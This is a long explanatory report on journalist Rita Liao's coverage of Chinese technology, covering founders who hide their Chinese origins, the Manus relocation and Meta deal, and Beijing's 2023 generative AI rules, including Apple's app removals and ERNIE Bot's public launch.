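# Rita Liao's reporting on Chinese AI startups and regulation

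## Rita Liao's career and the record of the reporting

Rita Liao is a journalist who covered China and Asia for TechCrunch, an American news site about startups and their investors. She worked there when Chinese companies built their first rivals to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and when the Chinese government wrote its first rules for such products. Before covering these subjects, she had spent several years as a business and technology reporter writing about Chinese apps, online shopping and cryptocurrency.

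### Career

Liao studied political science and visual arts at Bowdoin College in Maine. She once worked for a documentary production company and a mindfulness retreat center in New England, and later managed communications for the Asian accelerators of SOSV, a venture capital firm. (An accelerator gives young companies money and coaching, usually in return for shares.) She then wrote for TechNode, a news site about Chinese technology, and Tech in Asia, which covers startups across the continent. Roush (2024) described this history in *Liao moving to part-time role at TechCrunch*, written for the journalism news site Talking Biz News.

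In *How My China Tech Beat Fell Apart*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Liao wrote that she began covering technology in China in 2017. She also described herself as TechCrunch's only writer focused on China for five years. Neither she nor Roush gives the year she joined TechCrunch. If the five years ended in 2024, they began in about 2019, and she probably first reported on the sector in her earlier jobs.

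Liao was TechCrunch's "only writer focused on China," but at least one colleague also wrote about the country. Catherine Shu, a senior reporter, covered all Asian markets and helped write the site's internal guide to covering China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to Talking Biz News, which reported Shu's layoff.

On 19 February 2024 Roush reported that Liao would move to a part-time role in March. She left TechCrunch later that year, but neither she nor TechCrunch appears to have announced the date. ChinaTalk introduced her as "formerly at TechCrunch" when it ran her column, *How My China Tech Beat Fell Apart*, and the audio version is dated 11 December 2024. The order of posts in ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* fits that date, because the column comes directly after *Export Controls and HBM*, in which Wang discussed American trade rules of 2 December. Liao therefore left between March and early December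 2024. The later part of that range looks more likely, because the column opens with a founder who had "recently" pitched his company to TechCrunch through her.

By then Liao had her own project, Leapfrog, a podcast and newsletter about entrepreneurs who build companies outside their home countries. It began in June 2024 and was still running in the summer of 2026, when she published an issue set in Huaqiangbei, the electronics district of Shenzhen. An issue some months earlier covered her first year in the San Francisco Bay Area. Her biography on Reletter's *Leapfrog*, a directory entry for the newsletter, includes the line "Once covered China tech". The same listing has a post called "Something new", about overlooked technology stories from Turkey, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Under it, Liao added in October 2025 that she no longer wrote or managed "this newsletter". Leapfrog continued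 after that, so she may have meant a different publication.

### The range of the beat

When Liao started, American venture capital was pouring into China and investors in New York were eager to buy Chinese technology stocks. Her readers wanted to know how Chinese internet companies made money. She explained the "mini apps" that run inside the messaging service WeChat, and the "social commerce" of the shopping platform Pinduoduo, where customers recruit friends to get a lower price. Some of these analyses drew hundreds of thousands of views, by Liao's own count.

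In late 2020, Beijing began a series of crackdowns on technology companies, first on the payments group Ant and then on ride-hailing, online education and video games. Liao went from looking for promising startups to checking regulators' websites for the next policy that might cripple an industry. She tried to explain the wider effects to readers but found the work repetitive and "quickly became jaded". She was more interested in Chinese founders who were taking their companies abroad, whom she had begun to follow closely in 2020.

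China introduced rules for chatbots in 2023, about three years after Liao had started looking for a subject other than regulation. She had useful experience of how Chinese regulators worked and how companies reacted to them. But by her own account she had lost interest in legal detail, so she probably did not follow the drafting of the rules clause by clause.

In February 2024, more than a year into the worldwide boom in chatbots, Liao's professional biography did not mention AI. It listed her special interests as Chinese companies going global and "web3 projects with real-world applications". Web3 is a loose term for online services that run on blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Roush's notice and liveforever.club's *Rita Liao*, last updated on 1 February 2024, have nearly the same wording, which suggests that both drew on TechCrunch's own text. They should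 therefore count as one piece of evidence, and that text may already have been some years old in February 2024.

Cryptocurrency remained a prominent subject of Liao's work after she left daily reporting. The first guest on Leapfrog was Xin Yan, whose company EthSign was building a digital residency system on a blockchain and hoped to bring it to Sierra Leone. Another guest was a founder who had moved her family and her cryptocurrency business from China to Singapore. Liao also interviewed people who worked on electric cars, food distribution and self-driving delivery vans. Several of these industries used AI, and she usually covered it as one part of a company whose founder she wanted to understand.

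### Generative AI and the gap that ChatGPT left

AI was part of Chinese technology long before ChatGPT. Driverless vans, for example, use it to interpret sensor data and steer. Generative AI is a different branch, which produces text, images, audio, video or code.

A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. During training, the system repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in the text. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the correct continuation more probable. Over a vast amount of text, the model picks up grammar, facts and writing styles, and it can then plausibly continue almost any passage, including a question that calls for an answer. Developers usually train it further on examples of good replies before releasing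 it to the public as a chatbot.

ChatGPT made this technology famous, but it had no licence to operate in China. According to *China AI Apps* (2023), an article on the news site Voicebot, companies needed an administrative licence to offer generative AI products in China, and WeChat had already banned ChatGPT in 2022. People in China still wanted such tools. Shen reported in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* that Apple removed more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese App Store on 1 August 2023.

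Chinese companies therefore had a large home market in which ChatGPT could not openly compete. On 31 August 2023 TechNode reported that 11 of them had permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools. By April 2024 it was reporting that the chatbot from the startup Moonshot AI was on course to catch up with ERNIE Bot, from the search company Baidu. A month earlier, Baidu's chief executive had boasted that ERNIE could handle classical Chinese tasks that would "confuse" OpenAI's GPT models. Local developers could thus hope to compete on language as well as legal access.

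ChatGPT's absence explains why Chinese companies had an opening, but not why some did better than others, since all of them were equally protected from its competition. That protection was also incomplete. ChinaTalk's review of 2024 described OpenAI's "unceremonious exit from the Chinese market" in June of that year, so OpenAI must still have had some business there well after the missing licence had become a problem for ChatGPT.

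### AI-related work under Liao's name

Few individual articles can easily be attributed to Liao from sources outside TechCrunch, which is surprising given her many years on the beat. liveforever.club credits her with one, a report of 31 March 2022 on NovaXS Biotech, which develops needle-free injections. Neither that site, nor Roush, nor the notes to her podcast name her as the author of a TechCrunch article on AI.

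The podcast notes also link to TechCrunch articles on subjects close to hers, including one from 2021 on China's push for autonomous driving and one from May 2024 on the food-distribution company GrubMarket buying a startup called Butter for an "AI boost". Neither is on the list because Liao gave only titles, outlets and dates in *Leapfrog*, and she may have linked to colleagues' articles. China Film Insider has an author page for a Rita Liao, with an article about a Chinese film-review site's plans to sell shares to the public, but the page may belong to someone else with the same name.

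The AI-related work that carries Liao's name dates from 2024 and after. Most of it is interviews with founders, and only the ChinaTalk column is about the state of the China beat as a whole.

| Date | Work | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | *Leapfrog*, episode 3 | David Chang, who left Baidu as it was embracing AI, on his company's autonomous delivery vans |
| 4 September 2024 | *Leapfrog*, episode 6 | Lucy Gao on TabbyML, an AI coding assistant, and on her time at TikTok |
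| December 2024 | *How My China Tech Beat Fell Apart* | AI startups with Chinese founders and American customers |
| 23 December 2024 | *Leapfrog*, episode 8 | Raven Gao on PixAI, which generates anime-style characters |
| 2025, after February | *Leapfrog*, episode 10 | An essay, "Crypto churches and AI evangelism", narrated in an AI clone of Liao's voice |

None of the podcast founders in the table was building a general-purpose chatbot to rival ChatGPT. PixAI had more than five million users, mainly from the United States and Japan. TabbyML was an open-source alternative to GitHub Copilot, an American tool that helps programmers write code. These companies fit the subject Liao had chosen in 2020, founders who look for customers abroad, but they provide little evidence of how the Chinese government treats chatbots at home.

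Lucy Gao said in her interview that she had come to think TikTok's advantage might lie less in its algorithms than in its many employees around the world, who did highly manual work to attract users and keep them engaged. Chinese companies call this function *yunying*, or "operation". This was one former employee's judgment, which Liao passed on to listeners without testing it against company data.

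None of the work in the table contains Liao's own position on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The closest she comes is her interview with Raven Gao, who warned about emotional attachment to virtual characters and talked about why it is hard to prevent AI from doing harm. In her notes, Liao linked to a *New York Times* article on whether AI could be to blame for a teenager's suicide and asked what kind of relationship with AI society should want, but she did not answer the question.

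### What the evidence can show

Because so few articles can be attributed to Liao, an assessment of her reporting also has to draw on official documents, investment figures, news reports from the time, and what she has written about her own work.

Official documents are the best check on statements about regulation. The text of a rule shows what companies had to do and from what date, but much less about enforcement, which in China can depend on instructions that officials never publish. Investment figures can confirm that funding fell in a given year, though the totals depend on which deals a database has found and how it counts them. They don't show why an investor decided not to invest.

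Dated news reports are mainly useful for establishing the order of events. Shen wrote about Apple's removals about two weeks before the generative AI rules took effect, so Apple clearly acted before the deadline. But reporters who write on the day of an event have little chance to learn its consequences, and they often have to rely on what companies choose to disclose. For example, a report that a company had permission to release a chatbot is good evidence that permission was given, but it is poor evidence of how good the chatbot was.

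Liao is the best witness to what founders asked of her, how those requests changed over the years, and why she moved from one subject to another, none of which is recorded in any regulation or database. But she wrote her first-person column in late 2024, looking back over seven years, and left several of the companies unnamed, so outsiders cannot ask them for their side. The founders she dealt with were also unusual in that they had sought or received coverage from an American technology site, and many wanted American customers. A Chinese company that sold only at home had much less reason to care how TechCrunch described it.

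## Liao's own account of why Chinese startups hide their origins

Liao made her fullest argument about Chinese startups in her ChinaTalk column of 11 December 2024. She wrote that founders who wanted American customers had come to see the word "Chinese" as a danger to their companies, and that their efforts to avoid it had made her beat very hard to cover.

The column begins with an entrepreneur who was pitching his AI startup to TechCrunch. Liao asked him for a call, but he backed out at the last minute because he feared her byline would make the company look "too Chinese". The company was registered in Delaware and sold mostly to Americans, but it operated from Shanghai and California, and its co-founders were Chinese citizens. Liao was disappointed to lose the story but more troubled to realise he was probably right. She thought of herself as TechCrunch's "Chinese face", so her name alone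 could draw attention to the Chinese ties he wanted to hide.

### How "Chinese" became a liability

When Liao started on the beat in 2017, Chinese companies advertised their origins. They told foreign investors about a "China edge" of affordable engineers, hard work and reliable supply chains. Employees of fast-growing companies were also keen to talk to foreign reporters because they wanted someone to hold their employers to account.

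Liao dates the change to 2019, when the US government put the telecoms company Huawei and its affiliates on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that cut them off from American technology. Other Chinese companies that relied on the United States for technology, money or customers panicked, and founders began to trust foreign reporters less. Then, in late 2020, Beijing's crackdown on technology companies halted growth at home, and venture funding dried up. Many companies looked abroad, where the shopping site Shein and the video app TikTok were already taking off, just as Western suspicion of Chinese technology was growing.

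American suspicion explains why Chinese startups would hide their origins from foreign customers. The crackdown explains only why more of them needed those customers. By Liao's own dates, the suspicion also came first. In late 2020, when the crackdown had barely begun, a startup asked her to delete every mention of China.

Chinese regulators had also been driving companies abroad for longer than the column suggests. In her notes to episode 7 of *Leapfrog*, Liao wrote that a crackdown on video games in the late 2010s sent a wave of Chinese studios overseas. Her guest, Ada Liu, founded a startup to help them, because even studios with plenty of good developers often struggled to sell their games abroad.

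### Requests to remove "Chinese"

One evening in late 2020, a startup Liao had written about called and asked her to remove mentions of China from her article, because it wanted to be known as a "global" company. It had a small marketing and research team in Silicon Valley, but most of its engineers were in China. Liao replied that Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had operated offices in the United States for years without hiding their origins. She asked the startup to respect her editorial independence and never heard from it again.

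The company also had a variable interest entity (VIE), a structure in which an offshore company controls a Chinese business by contract. Founders use it because China restricts foreign ownership in certain industries, including many internet services. They usually set up a holding company somewhere like the Cayman Islands, and foreign investors buy shares in it. The holding company owns a subsidiary in China, which signs contracts with a separate Chinese company that has the necessary licences and runs the business. Chinese citizens, often the founders, legally own the licensed company, but the contracts give the subsidiary control over it and a right to its profits.

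A foreign shareholder in such a group therefore does not own the licensed business and depends on contracts being enforceable in China. The arrangement has been common since the internet company Sina used it to list in the United States in 2000, according to the Singapore law firm Allen & Gledhill (2023). Chinese rules from 2023 require companies with a VIE that list overseas to explain why they use one and what the risks are, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2023). The structure was awkward for the startup's argument with Liao because a company needs a VIE only if it has a business inside China, so having one is evidence of a Chinese connection.

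In late 2021 a different founder asked Liao to remove "Chinese" from a few old stories because he feared the word would scare off American customers. He had worked in Silicon Valley and gone home to start an AI business, but ran into the pandemic and the crackdown. He turned to the American market instead, where clients were uneasy about the company's origins.

To reassure them, the company took what Liao called "de-China" measures. It moved its legal home to another country, relocated its managers, arranged for Chinese investors to sell their shares, and changed the founders' nationality. Such measures don't necessarily change where a company's engineers work, and Liao did not say where this company's engineers were.

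### Manus moves to Singapore

The AI company Manus took several of these steps in public. Its product is an agent, software that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports without constant instructions. The developer, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. ChinaTechNews reported in *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) that the developer launched Manus in March 2025, presented it as a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, linked the move to American pressure. The move came about three months after the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus.

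If the aim was to become acceptable to Americans, Manus succeeded when Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. But Chinese officials opened a review, and in March 2026 they called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. They then barred both men from leaving the country, according to Reuters sources cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw (Crellin, 2026).

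Manus then moved back towards its Chinese backers. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) named Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund among the early investors taking part in a buyback. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. According to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), Manus was independent again by 8 October, and its parent had raised more than $500 million in a round that included the same three investors. The headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars.

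In 2024 Liao described redomiciling as a way to calm Western customers, and she did not discuss whether Beijing might object. She had little reason to at the time. *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*, an analysis by the British think tank BISI, says Manus's relocation initially raised no alarm in Beijing because offshore structures were common. But it also points out that Manus had built its product entirely in China, which moving the headquarters and dismissing the Chinese team could not change. A founder who moves abroad now has to satisfy two governments, and steps that please one may provoke the other. DeepLearning.AI's *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* says the "Singapore strategy" no longer gives founders the same freedom to raise foreign money.

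### Is a Delaware company Chinese?

Liao wrote that journalists often have to make a subjective judgment about when a company stops being Chinese. The company in her opening case is hard to classify. It is registered in the United States and most of its customers are American, but its co-founders are Chinese citizens and it operates from both countries.

China's securities regulator has a test of its own for companies that want to sell shares abroad. Under the 2023 rules, an overseas-registered company counts as a Chinese business listing indirectly if it meets two conditions, which Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, set out:

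- Chinese companies in the group account for more than half of its revenue, profits, total assets or net assets.
- The business operates mainly in China, or most of its senior managers are Chinese citizens or live there.

If the co-founders make up most of the senior management, the Delaware company meets the condition on managers, however much time they spend in California. The financial condition depends on its accounts. If American customers pay the Delaware parent, which also owns the software, and the Shanghai office only employs engineers, the Chinese part of the group would have almost no revenue and few assets. The company would then probably fall outside the rule, unless the Chinese part recorded most of the profit. If the Shanghai office owned the software, the rule could apply, even with the same engineers, founders and product.

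The test is about share listings, so it can't settle what a news article should call a startup. But it shows that even the Chinese government gives little weight to where a company is registered, which is the fact a founder can change most easily. The planning agency went further in the Manus case, intervening even though the company had already moved its headquarters and key staff out of China.

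Readers lose different things when an article leaves out Shanghai. A customer may want to know whether employees in China can see its data. An investor needs to know that Beijing might block a sale or stop the founders from travelling. If the young company has many engineers, anyone curious about the business would miss part of the reason it could afford them. Simply calling the company "Chinese" doesn't give any of these readers a precise answer. It would be more useful, and fairer to the company, to say that it is registered in Delaware, has offices in Shanghai and California, and has founders with Chinese citizenship.

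### Disclosure and harm

That sentence contains what the founder who backed out of the call had hoped to keep out of print. The request in late 2021 made Liao realise that she could harm young startups "just by doing my job". Many other founders she featured later asked her to play down their Chinese ties. She wanted to write about their upbringing, their education abroad, their investors and their engineers, but all of these subjects revealed links to China and could invite scrutiny from foreign governments. She was unwilling to drop her journalistic principles or ignore the possible damage.

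Liao reported that clients of one company had concerns, but she gave no example of a lost contract or a failed investment, so it is unclear how serious the damage was. She also gave too little support for her view that the suspicion was unfair. It may well have been unfair to a company that kept no sensitive data and had moved its whole team, but it would have been more reasonable towards one whose staff in China could read customers' files. A reporter usually can't check which is the case, and leaving out a company's connection to China would prevent customers, who bear the risk, from deciding for themselves.

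The request to change old articles is easier to judge, because the company was based in China when Liao wrote about it. "Chinese" was accurate, and deleting it would have falsified the record. A dated note saying the company had since moved would have corrected a misleading impression without hiding anything. Liao did not tell her readers how she responded.

Liao's answer was the *Leapfrog* podcast, which gave founders half an hour or more to explain themselves. She said that it followed entrepreneurs across borders without labelling their nationality, but she did label some of them. In the title of episode 3, a guest says that Chinese entrepreneurs "now need a political science degree", and episode 4 is about "a Chinese founder's Singapore move". Long interviews made the label less of a problem because listeners also heard the rest of the person's history, but she still needed to use it.

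### Evidence beyond the three cases

The column describes three cases in detail and refers to "many" others without giving a number. These cases are good evidence that founders were trying to hide their origins by late 2020 and still doing so in 2024, but they cannot show what share of Chinese startups did this. Liao had to rely on the founders' own accounts of their reasons, and the column includes no American customer confirming that being labeled Chinese would have lost them a sale.

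Liao discussed the subject again on 18 February 2026 as a guest on a podcast about private equity. According to Braude's (2026) summary in *Why China-based startups prefer to be called "global"*, she said geopolitics and investor caution made it hard for startups to admit to being Chinese. Investor caution was an addition to the explanation in her column, where founders worried mainly about customers. David Chang, the guest on episode 3 of *Leapfrog*, had already discussed how difficult it was for Chinese companies to raise American money. He chose to keep ties with both countries and expand through Japan, which he considered the best springboard for Chinese founders.

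Other *Leapfrog* guests had different reasons to move or keep quiet. Leah, the cryptocurrency founder, moved to Singapore for clearer regulation and a freer education for her children. Liao noted that some people in the same industry stayed in China but kept a low profile to avoid the attention of Beijing, which had cracked down on cryptocurrency trading. They had no office or company registration there, and their teams were scattered around the world. Emma Meng was introducing Chinese electric cars to the United Arab Emirates, which wanted to learn from China's industry. A Chinese origin was a selling point there, so the fear described in the column is probably specific to the United States and countries that share its suspicions.

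Jing Yang, a reporter at the technology news site The Information, told the host Bernard Leong in *The Real Reason Chinese AI Startups Are Going Global with Jing Yang* that a company could no longer serve China and the rest of the world at once. She said founders of consumer software used to build a business in China and expand later, but now had to choose between the two on the first day. Her account supports Liao's claim that the old route abroad had closed, but it covers the choice of market more than concealment. Founders may also move for money. Ang (2026), in *Asia's founders are decamping to the U.S*, connected the departures with a long slump in venture funding across Asia, which would affect founders who had nothing to hide.

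### Party influence

One frustrated entrepreneur told Liao, "We work for no government. We just want to build businesses." She sympathised, but added that this apolitical attitude now seemed unrealistic. A reader commenting under the column went further, writing that the Chinese Communist Party had its "fingers, or more" in every Chinese company of any consequence.

Scholars have made narrower versions of this point. After the Manus decision, Dylan Loh, an associate professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, said that Beijing wanted to stop talent, technology, data and capital from leaking out in strategic areas such as AI, and was "prepared to act" (NTU, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*, 2026). Economy (2025), a China specialist at the Hoover Institution, discussed with the investor Gary Rieschel how government directives shape the technology that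 businesses use. If they are right, founders' intentions offer customers limited protection, because the state can make demands that founders cannot refuse.

A government can have power over a company without controlling its daily business. If officials had been directing Manus, they probably would not have let it dismiss its Chinese staff, move to Singapore and sell itself to Meta, and then spent months undoing the sale. The founders and the state wanted different things. The crackdown that began in 2020 also makes little sense if the party already ran the companies it was punishing.

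The entrepreneur's account of his motives is also plausible. In *The China Tech Canon*, Afra Wang described how Lei Jun, later a prominent founder, read a history of Silicon Valley as a student in 1987 and dreamed of building a world-class company. Ambitions like his can be entirely commercial, and the state may still intervene once a company succeeds.

The reader's claim was only about companies "of any consequence", but it could soon apply to the small startups Liao was worried about harming, because an AI startup can become consequential very quickly. Manus went from its launch to a $2 billion sale in about nine months.

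## Reporting on Beijing's generative AI rules and the first approved chatbots

Companies that wanted to offer a chatbot inside China had to deal with officials before the public could use it, under rules that took shape between April and August 2023. At Manus, by contrast, Chinese officials stepped in only when Meta tried to buy the company.

### From the April draft to the July rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It adopted the rules at a meeting on 23 May, according to the official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (CAC, 2023). Six other government bodies agreed to them, including the ministries for science, industry and public security. The final version, known as the Interim Measures, is dated 10 July, but the CAC released it on 13 July and it took effect on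 15 August. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, point out that a law passed by the National People's Congress can take several years.

An online archive of AI policy documents has English translations of both versions: AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). These are the main differences:

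| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Art. 2: services to the public in mainland China; research and internal use are exempt |
| Training data | Art. 7: providers answer for the legality of their sources and must "ensure" accuracy and diversity | Art. 7: data and underlying models need lawful sources; providers take "effective measures" to improve accuracy and diversity |
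| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: content "shall be true and accurate" | Art. 4(5): effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Illegal output | Art. 15: filter it, and retrain the model or take similar steps within three months | Art. 14: stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Users' names | Art. 9: users must give their real identity | No equivalent article |
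| Security assessment | Art. 6: all public services, before launch | Art. 17: services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties | Art. 20: existing laws; where they are silent, warnings, suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: existing laws; where they are silent, warnings, orders to correct, and suspension |

The change on accuracy mattered most to developers. Language models sometimes invent facts, so no company could have promised that everything its chatbot wrote would be true. The three-month deadline was also a problem, especially for open-source developers, who would have had to keep retraining old models. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* attributes the softer wording to consultation with industry and to the science ministry and the national planning agency, which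 had joined the CAC as co-authors and cared more about innovation.

Some early commentary made the final text sound more lenient than it was. Article 7(1) still requires providers to use lawful data sources, although the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reports that the CAC removed their responsibility for the sources' legality. The CAC also dropped a fine of at most about $14,000, but that was trivial for a company like Baidu, and the penalties in China's cybersecurity and data laws still applied. The final text was stricter than the draft in one respect, because it added a requirement to report illegal content, and users who broke the law, to the authorities.

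Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, concluded from the missing article on real names that people could now "technically" use chatbots anonymously. They overlooked the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which had been in force since January. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulators' term for using AI to create or alter text, sound and images. Article 9 of those provisions requires companies to verify users' identities, for example through a mobile phone number. A law firm's comparison of the two texts, *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), did warn that real-name duties might still apply under other rules.

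### Who has to file

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Article 22 defines three terms, but not this one. The phrase comes from earlier internet rules, where it typically meant the larger social media platforms, according to Zou and Zhang. A chatbot that answers anyone's questions about politics could easily fall under it too, so the CAC narrowed the duty less than the wording suggests. The clearest exemption is for companies that use AI only internally.

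In an algorithm filing, a company describes its service, the type of algorithm, the content it will display and the results of its own assessment. It must report later changes within ten days. The security assessment became more specific in February 2024, when a national standards committee issued requirements for training data, models and safety measures.

The generative service itself also requires a separate filing. In Yin, Deng and colleagues' *Cybersecurity 2026*, lawyers at Fangda Partners describe a "dual filing" system in which providers submit the algorithm filing to the central CAC and the generative AI filing to its provincial office. The central CAC then records the completed filing. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs just a simpler registration with the local office.

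Jia and Wang noticed that Article 17, unlike the draft, does not explicitly require companies to finish these steps before launch. The omission made little practical difference. Dugar's Reuters story, *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK*, reported that Chinese companies had built dozens of models but held back their public chatbots until the rules were final and officials had approved the products.

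### Apple's removals

On 1 August, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Shen took the figure from Qimai, a Chinese company that tracks app stores. One of the apps, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth among paid apps. Another, OpenCat, gave users access to ChatGPT. But Apple also removed Spark, a chatbot that the Chinese voice-recognition company iFlytek had built on its own language model and launched with much publicity on 29 June.

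OpenCat's developer posted Apple's notice online. Apple wrote that the app included content "that is illegal in China" and that deep synthesis services needed permits, including a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). In the longest published extract, printed in Gizmodo's *Apple Removes Dozens of AI Apps From Chinese App Store*, Apple objected that OpenCat was "associated with ChatGPT, which does not have requisite permits to operate in China".

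Apple was therefore invoking the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which were already in force. They took effect on 10 January 2023, according to the translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Article 23 includes "question-and-answer dialogues" in the definition of deep synthesis, so the provisions covered chatbots. Article 13 requires app stores to check whether such services have completed their assessments and filings, and to act against those that break the rules, if necessary by removing them.

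Apple was enforcing a rule that had taken effect almost seven months earlier, although many reports presented the removals as early enforcement of the Interim Measures. The Measures' approaching deadline may still explain why Apple acted that week, since its notice also mentioned tighter regulation of generative AI.

The reference to an MIIT licence is harder to explain, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions require filings and assessments but don't mention such a licence. Apple probably meant the telecoms licence that many online services in China need whether or not they use AI.

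It is also unclear whether officials ordered the removals. TechNode quoted Apple's notice as describing them as "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government". The extracts in Shen's article and in Gizmodo do not include that phrase and refer to Apple's own review of the app. Apple did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's request for comment. In April 2024, however, it told Fortune (2024) that the CAC had ordered it to remove certain apps over national security concerns, and that it had to follow local laws "even when we disagree".

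TechNode also cited an unnamed source close to the regulators, who blamed the apps' poor standards for collecting and using data and expected them to be gone for a long time. iFlytek's Spark returned after 12 hours, following what the company called an update. Apps that relied on ChatGPT could not return as quickly, because their developers could not obtain permits on OpenAI's behalf. Baidu's ERNIE Bot stayed in the store throughout, though only people with an invitation code could use it. That restriction may have protected it, since Baidu could argue that the bot was not yet serving the public.

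Apple had removed apps for lack of a licence before. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, in 2017 it took down dozens of VPN apps, which let users get around China's internet blocks, and in 2020 it took down more than 30,000 apps, mostly games. Apple's contract with developers requires every app to obey the law wherever it is offered, which makes such removals simple. This is convenient for Chinese regulators because Apple can shut out developers anywhere in the world, including those whom Chinese officials could not easily fine.

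The news index texxr links Liao to coverage of these removals, the closest thing to a known AI story from her years at TechCrunch. AppleMagazine credits TechCrunch with quoting Apple's email to OpenCat but does not name the reporter. These sources don't show what Liao wrote or whether she identified the older rule.

### ERNIE Bot opens to the public

Baidu introduced ERNIE Bot in March 2023 to invited users only. While it waited for approval to release the chatbot to the public, it built the underlying model into its search engine and other products. The company announced the approval on 30 August and opened ERNIE Bot to everyone the next day, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. Within 12 hours of the announcement, ERNIE Bot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's Chinese app store.

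Reports differ on whether the first group had eight or eleven members. Cheyenne Dong wrote in TechNode that officials had approved eight companies and research institutes based in Beijing or Shanghai, including Baidu, TikTok's owner ByteDance, the AI company SenseTime, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The count of eleven also includes Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek, which are based in other cities and which Beijing News described as preparing to launch. Alibaba was on neither list, but a source at its cloud business said its chatbot had also completed the filing.

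The news agency AFP tested ERNIE Bot on subjects that China censors, and Hong Kong Free Press (2023) published the results. The chatbot described Taiwan as "part of the sacred territory of the People's Republic of China". When asked what happened in China in 1989, it replied that it had no "relevant information", and it blocked a more specific question about 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. It also blocked a question about how many Uyghurs the government had detained in Xinjiang.

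Other answers departed from the official line. In reply to a question in English, ERNIE Bot credited Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, with "significant contributions to Taiwan's democratic development". When asked a more delicately worded question about Xinjiang, it said some people believed the "training centres" there were compulsory. AFP asked only a few questions, but its results show that a completed filing did not guarantee that every answer would be acceptable. Baidu may have prepared less thoroughly for questions in English, or for wording its filters did not recognise.

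The test also helps clarify what "accuracy" means in the Interim Measures. A chatbot with no information about 1989 is plainly inaccurate. But Article 4(1) bans content that endangers national security or harms the country's image, and Baidu had far more to fear from breaking that ban than from leaving out a historical event.

### Licence, approval or registration?

Press accounts used different words for what Baidu had obtained. Dugar used "approval". Zeyi Yang of MIT Technology Review did too, in an article headlined "Chinese ChatGPT alternatives just got approved for the general public". That headline was widely copied, but it is not Liao's. Dong used "permission", "approval" and "filing" in the same article. Voicebot, like Apple, had referred to a licence.

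The legal term for the procedure is filing, or *bei'an* in Chinese. In principle, a company that files gives the authorities information and does not have to wait for them to grant a licence. But Baidu and its rivals did wait, so "approval" fairly describes how the procedure worked.

The word "licence" is misleading. Article 23 of the Interim Measures requires providers to obtain any permits that other laws require. Duan and colleagues found no law that required one for generative AI as such, so Voicebot's statement about licences is too broad. A chatbot may need a telecoms licence, as may an online service that doesn't use AI.

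The term "registration" has since become ambiguous too. Cui (2025), in China Daily, used "registered" for services that had completed the national filing, but officials now also use the word for the simpler local procedure that covers apps built on someone else's model.

### The startup reporter and the lawyers

"Regulations are crucial news, but over time they become repetitive and demoralizing," Liao wrote in her ChinaTalk column. She was describing the years after the 2020 crackdown, but the remark also suits the chatbot rules. The Interim Measures refer providers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions for labelling and to rules on recommendation algorithms for filing. The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation appears repeatedly.

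The repetition is tedious to report, but it is necessary for understanding Apple's removals. A reporter who had stopped reading by January 2023 would have missed the duty on app stores, and in August would probably have written that Apple was acting on a law not yet in force.

Lawyers could also miss things. Duan and colleagues correctly wrote in their 18 July analysis that generative AI needed no licence of its own, but two weeks later Apple removed apps partly because they lacked a licence. A developer who had read only the legal commentary would have been badly prepared. By calling developers that week, a reporter could have learned what Apple was demanding and which apps were returning.

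Talking to founders is less useful for reporting on rules without obvious immediate effects. The exemption for internal use was very important to companies selling AI tools to other businesses, but nothing dramatic happened to them on 15 August. Interviews with founders also leave out the concerns of users. Zou and Zhang point out that the Interim Measures give no right of appeal to users whose accounts a provider restricts or closes.

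Liao's preference for founders with customers abroad also limited the reporting. The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company like PixAI may never have needed to file.

### Rules since 2023

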